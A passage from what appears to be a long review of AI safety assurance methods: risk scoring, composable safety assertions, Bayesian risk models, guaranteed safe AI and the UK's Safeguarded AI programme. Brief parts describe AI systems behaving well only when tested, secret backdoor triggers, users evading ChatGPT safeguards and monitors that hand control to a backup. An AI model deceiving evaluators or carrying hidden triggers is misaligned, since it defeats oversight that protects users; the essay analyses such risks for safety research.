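Karim and colleagues state that the scores, which are not probabilities, are "not calibrated to monetary or physical loss units" and are only for comparison. But the last row of the table shows that even the comparison between the robot and the bank agent mostly reflects the values somebody assigned to severity and amplification. The rest of the formula, including the Markov chain, changes the ratio of the two scores by about half a per cent.

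The chance of catastrophe also affects the score only through K, which is a ratio. A control that reduces the chance from 77 to 51 per cent has the same K as one that reduces it from 0.77 to 0.51 per cent. The two systems get the same score unless the experts' other ratings reflect the difference.

The framework is more useful for comparing controls within one system, because the experts' five values then stay the same and only K changes. For the robot, weaker detection or a weaker response raised the score most. But this ranking is only as reliable as the rates in the Markov chain, which were default values, not measurements. A simulation of 5,000 runs gave the robot an average score close to the calculated one, but the simulation used the same model, so the agreement is weak evidence about real robots.

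The paper's composition theorem states that a path has a well-defined score if the path is valid, the five values exist and K is well defined. The proof consists of putting the values into the formula. The theorem therefore ensures that every valid path gets a number, but it isn't the rule the payment company needs, because it doesn't derive that number from the risks of the components along the path. It also has no rule for combining the scores of several paths into one for the system.

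Such a rule would be easy to add if the scores were expected losses in euros. Expected losses can be added whether or not the failures are independent. As long as two failures together cost no more than the sum of their separate costs, the total over all paths would be an upper limit on the expected loss from those paths. The company would need to replace its expert ratings with measured frequencies and costs.

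Dependence can also make the formula's result inaccurate. Two controls that each halve the chance of catastrophe give a K of 4 if their effects are independent, but only 2 if they stop the same failures. Karim and colleagues warn against multiplying the effects of overlapping controls, and acknowledge that they treat the five values in the numerator as independent.

### Safety assertions that travel with the components

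Developers often change AI systems every week, which is too fast for a safety case written by hand. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which attaches machine-readable safety assertions to data sets, models and tools. Each assertion records a property, how testers measured it, the result, the evidence and the conditions under which it holds. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the tested file, so nobody can mistake an old result for evidence about a new model.

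Rules update the assertions as developers change and combine the parts. In the main example, a chatbot looks up answers in 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. The developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the software records the weighted average, 0.92, for the enlarged collection. That average is correct for the documents, but if the chatbot answers half of the users' questions from the new ones, the average accuracy of the material it uses is only 0.875.

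For models that vote, Zhao suggests taking the lowest of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate, but the majority vote can be less robust than any of the models. Suppose three models each answer correctly under 60 per cent of attacks, and whenever any of them fails, exactly two do. The majority is then correct under only 40 per cent of attacks. The estimate would be safe if the models always failed together, but an engineer would have to establish that first.

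Another rule makes a general claim depend on more specific ones. The chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its data have certified accuracy and its search component finds the relevant documents often enough. Both conditions are sensible but not sufficient, because the language model can still misreport an accurate document.

Some rules require a new measurement. A model can memorise some of its training data, so Zhao replaces the yes-or-no assertion that a data set is free of personal information with a measured score for the model. This is a sound way to handle a property that does not carry over from the data to the model, although the score comes from a test and is not derived from the assertion.

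The case study walks through this one illustrative chatbot, whose factual error rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent after several weeks in use. The software alerts the engineers because the rate is above the 3 per cent limit, and restores the previous version because it is also above 4 per cent. This shows how a safety case could stay up to date and trigger action without waiting for a committee. However, the 5 per cent figure comes from checking 1,000 answers from the complete chatbot. No rule derives it from the 0.92 or any other assertion about a component. The framework keeps track of evidence, which is useful when a part changes, but it lacks the proved combination rules that ScenicProver uses to build its assurance cases.

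### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

For some AI systems, the harm that matters happens far outside the system. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how analysts could estimate the risk that people use AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and some risks of losing control of AI.

Murray and colleagues published a method in 2025 that starts with concrete scenarios. For a cyberattack, analysts estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage a successful attack does. They first set these numbers for attackers without AI, using historical data. Experts then judge how much an AI model with certain benchmark results would change each number. Software draws many random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage for each draw, which gives a distribution of annual losses.

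The result is a risk estimate with probabilities and units. But most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker's AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak at such work. Each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a strong model and 10 per cent with a weak one. On average, each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the five averages gives about a 3 per cent chance that the whole attack succeeds. But a strong model completes all five steps 59 per cent of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the true chance is about 30 per cent.

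A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. Here, the model's strength would be one variable, with an arrow to each of the five steps. The network can also be used to update the probabilities as evidence arrives. If the first step succeeds, the probability that the model is strong rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the predicted chance of success at the next step from 50 to 82 per cent.

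The calculation can account for a common influence only if the diagram includes it, as with the shared supplier list in the fault tree. Each additional yes-or-no influence also doubles the size of a table, and someone has to supply a probability for every row. Standard networks cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who adapt to each other.

The probabilities come from tests, past incidents and experts, and Jackson and colleagues describe problems with all three sources. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but not how often somebody will use it or with what result. Incident reports are incomplete and often do not record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, it will become harder to tell how well they would have done without it.

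Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some researchers ask language models to estimate risks in the role of experts. This is much cheaper, and some of the models' estimates have correlated well with those of people. But a language model would be estimating the danger of systems like itself, and it could miss the same things they miss. A correlation with human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy when the experts disagree with one another.

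No one can check the final risk estimates against a record of AI catastrophes. Researchers can test parts of a risk model, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a particular task. They can also vary uncertain inputs to see which ones affect the estimate. These checks can expose a bad assumption, but a risk model that passes them could still be wrong about the overall risk.

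Because any model covers only some scenarios, workshop participants suggested treating many of the results as lower bounds. This is reasonable if the estimates for the covered scenarios are sound, but if the experts have greatly exaggerated them, the total could be too high even with many scenarios missing. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough.

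Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of annual losses but still show that the same safeguard reduces them most. That could be enough for a company deciding where to spend money, but not for a regulator enforcing a numerical limit.

Regulators have nevertheless begun to ask for such models. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act calls on signatories that develop the most advanced models to carry out both risk modelling and risk estimation. It calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what they are. Two companies could therefore use different scenarios, rules for dependence and experts, and report figures that are not comparable.

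### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to rely on proof wherever possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

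Suppose an AI plans the operation of an electricity grid. The world model describes the power lines and the range of possible customer demand, and the specification forbids overloading a line. The AI proposes a plan, and the verifier checks it against every level of demand in the range. If the check fails, the plan does not run. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* works similarly, but here the world model has to cover all future effects that matter for safety, not just what can happen during one tool call.

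The strongest result is a proof that the AI never violates the specification in the world model. A weaker result is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and a still weaker one is an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 and above strong enough. Ordinary testing and automated searches for dangerous inputs rank below level 8.

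Composition helps with verification because engineers can prove separately that each component meets its contract. If a learned component has no specification, software can sometimes infer one from the requirements of the whole system, as with the taxiway network. Starting with the system helps because "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to define than "the camera system recognises every pedestrian".

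### The case for the approach

The best argument for guaranteed safe AI is that testing becomes less reliable as AI becomes more capable. A capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. Somebody might also have trained it to misbehave in response to a secret trigger, which can be practically impossible to find by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof about every output that reaches the world does not depend on the AI's honesty or on anyone understanding how the AI produced the output.

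Another advantage is that outsiders can examine the assumptions. If a company's safety claim rests on a world model, a regulator can dispute a particular equation in it. The company can also reuse the world model and the specification when it replaces the AI, so each new guarantee should take less work, which is one of the main reasons engineers want composition.

Dalrymple and colleagues are less convincing on redundancy. They multiply failure rates only if the failures are independent, but one of their examples is a group of different models that look for malicious inputs, and such models may not fail independently. In Yang's experiments, language-model judges often missed the same cases.

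### Proofs about a model of the world

The main objection is that a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules from which to derive strong guarantees. Even if they had them, a verifier would need far more data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. Dickson gives the example of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land.

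Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, not an exact one. A sound overapproximation allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. For example, a model can correctly limit a temperature to below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If a plan is safe at every temperature below 50, it can be shown to be safe without knowing the exact starting conditions.

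An overapproximation answers the objection that every model is a simplification, but not the objection that a model may leave something out, because it is sound only if it includes everything that can happen. The analyst could miss something the surroundings might do, just as they could miss a failure mode. A very cautious model is more likely to be sound, but it may include so many possible behaviours that no useful plan passes the check.

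Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the possibility of error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 10,000. The formula requires the probability of error at each step to be at most ε given that the model has been right so far. Without that condition, the union bound gives 1 − nε, which is zero for 10,000 steps.

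The harder problem is finding ε. It measures the difference between the model and the world, so a proof within the model cannot establish it. Observations can help, but accurate past predictions may not be enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of world models that AI systems use for planning, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. An AI that searches for plans that pass the verifier may find the rare cases where the model is wrong, even if it is not trying to deceive anyone.

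Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to predict what such plans will do. But an attacker only has to predict the outcome of one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that passes the check. People would also have to understand the model well enough to trust it, which an attacker does not need.

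### Monitors and narrower tasks

Ammann proposes a monitor as a second defence. It compares what happens with what the model allows and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ. In one design, the verifier proves only that for the next two steps the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover. This is much easier than proving that the AI's controller will be safe indefinitely, but the backup and the proof of recovery also depend on a world model.

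One critic commented under Ammann's post that monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This seems mistaken, because a guarantee that holds only under an assumption is more useful if a monitor can detect when the assumption fails, as with the monitors for agents' contracts. The critic also called the approach "vaporware". The complaint that nobody had demonstrated it on a suitably difficult system was fairer.

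In biology, the difficulty of a safety proof depends heavily on the choice of task. Some supporters hoped to prove that a given piece of DNA could not help make a dangerous virus. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replied that a cautious model could rule out infection by checking every protein of a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. This check would also reject some useful medicines, and Ammann admits that it is too hard to do at present.

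Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and engineers would prove that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. The proof would cover only whether the machine keeps to the list, and the board would be responsible for the biology. The payment company took a similar approach when it limited its planner to a list of approved suppliers.

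According to Ammann, the approach works best where people have a solid scientific understanding of the surroundings, as in electricity grids or supply chains. Ammann does not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. This excludes much of what people use language models for, including the advice on whether to sign a contract.

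### From guarantees to tools

The largest test of these ideas so far is a British government programme with a budget of £59 million. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for using powerful AI only behind a verifying gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on such gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for modelling and verification.

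The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs the programme, has also cancelled a planned second round of projects with physical systems, though the first round will be completed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI advanced faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. This is a serious problem for the original plan, because a gatekeeper and its proof offer no protection against an attacker who can run an equally capable model without the gatekeeper.

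The change of plan does not show that the method fails, and researchers have not abandoned it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area. AI has also made verification much easier, as Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show. Progress on world models and specifications is less visible, which supports Dickson's view that these parts are more difficult.

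Ammann still wants to build a common language in which engineers can combine different kinds of models, such as models of a program that runs in discrete steps and of a machine that moves continuously. The first applications, however, will be in cybersecurity, where the world model can leave out the people who use the program. It can consist largely of processors and operating systems, which engineers designed and can describe in detail.
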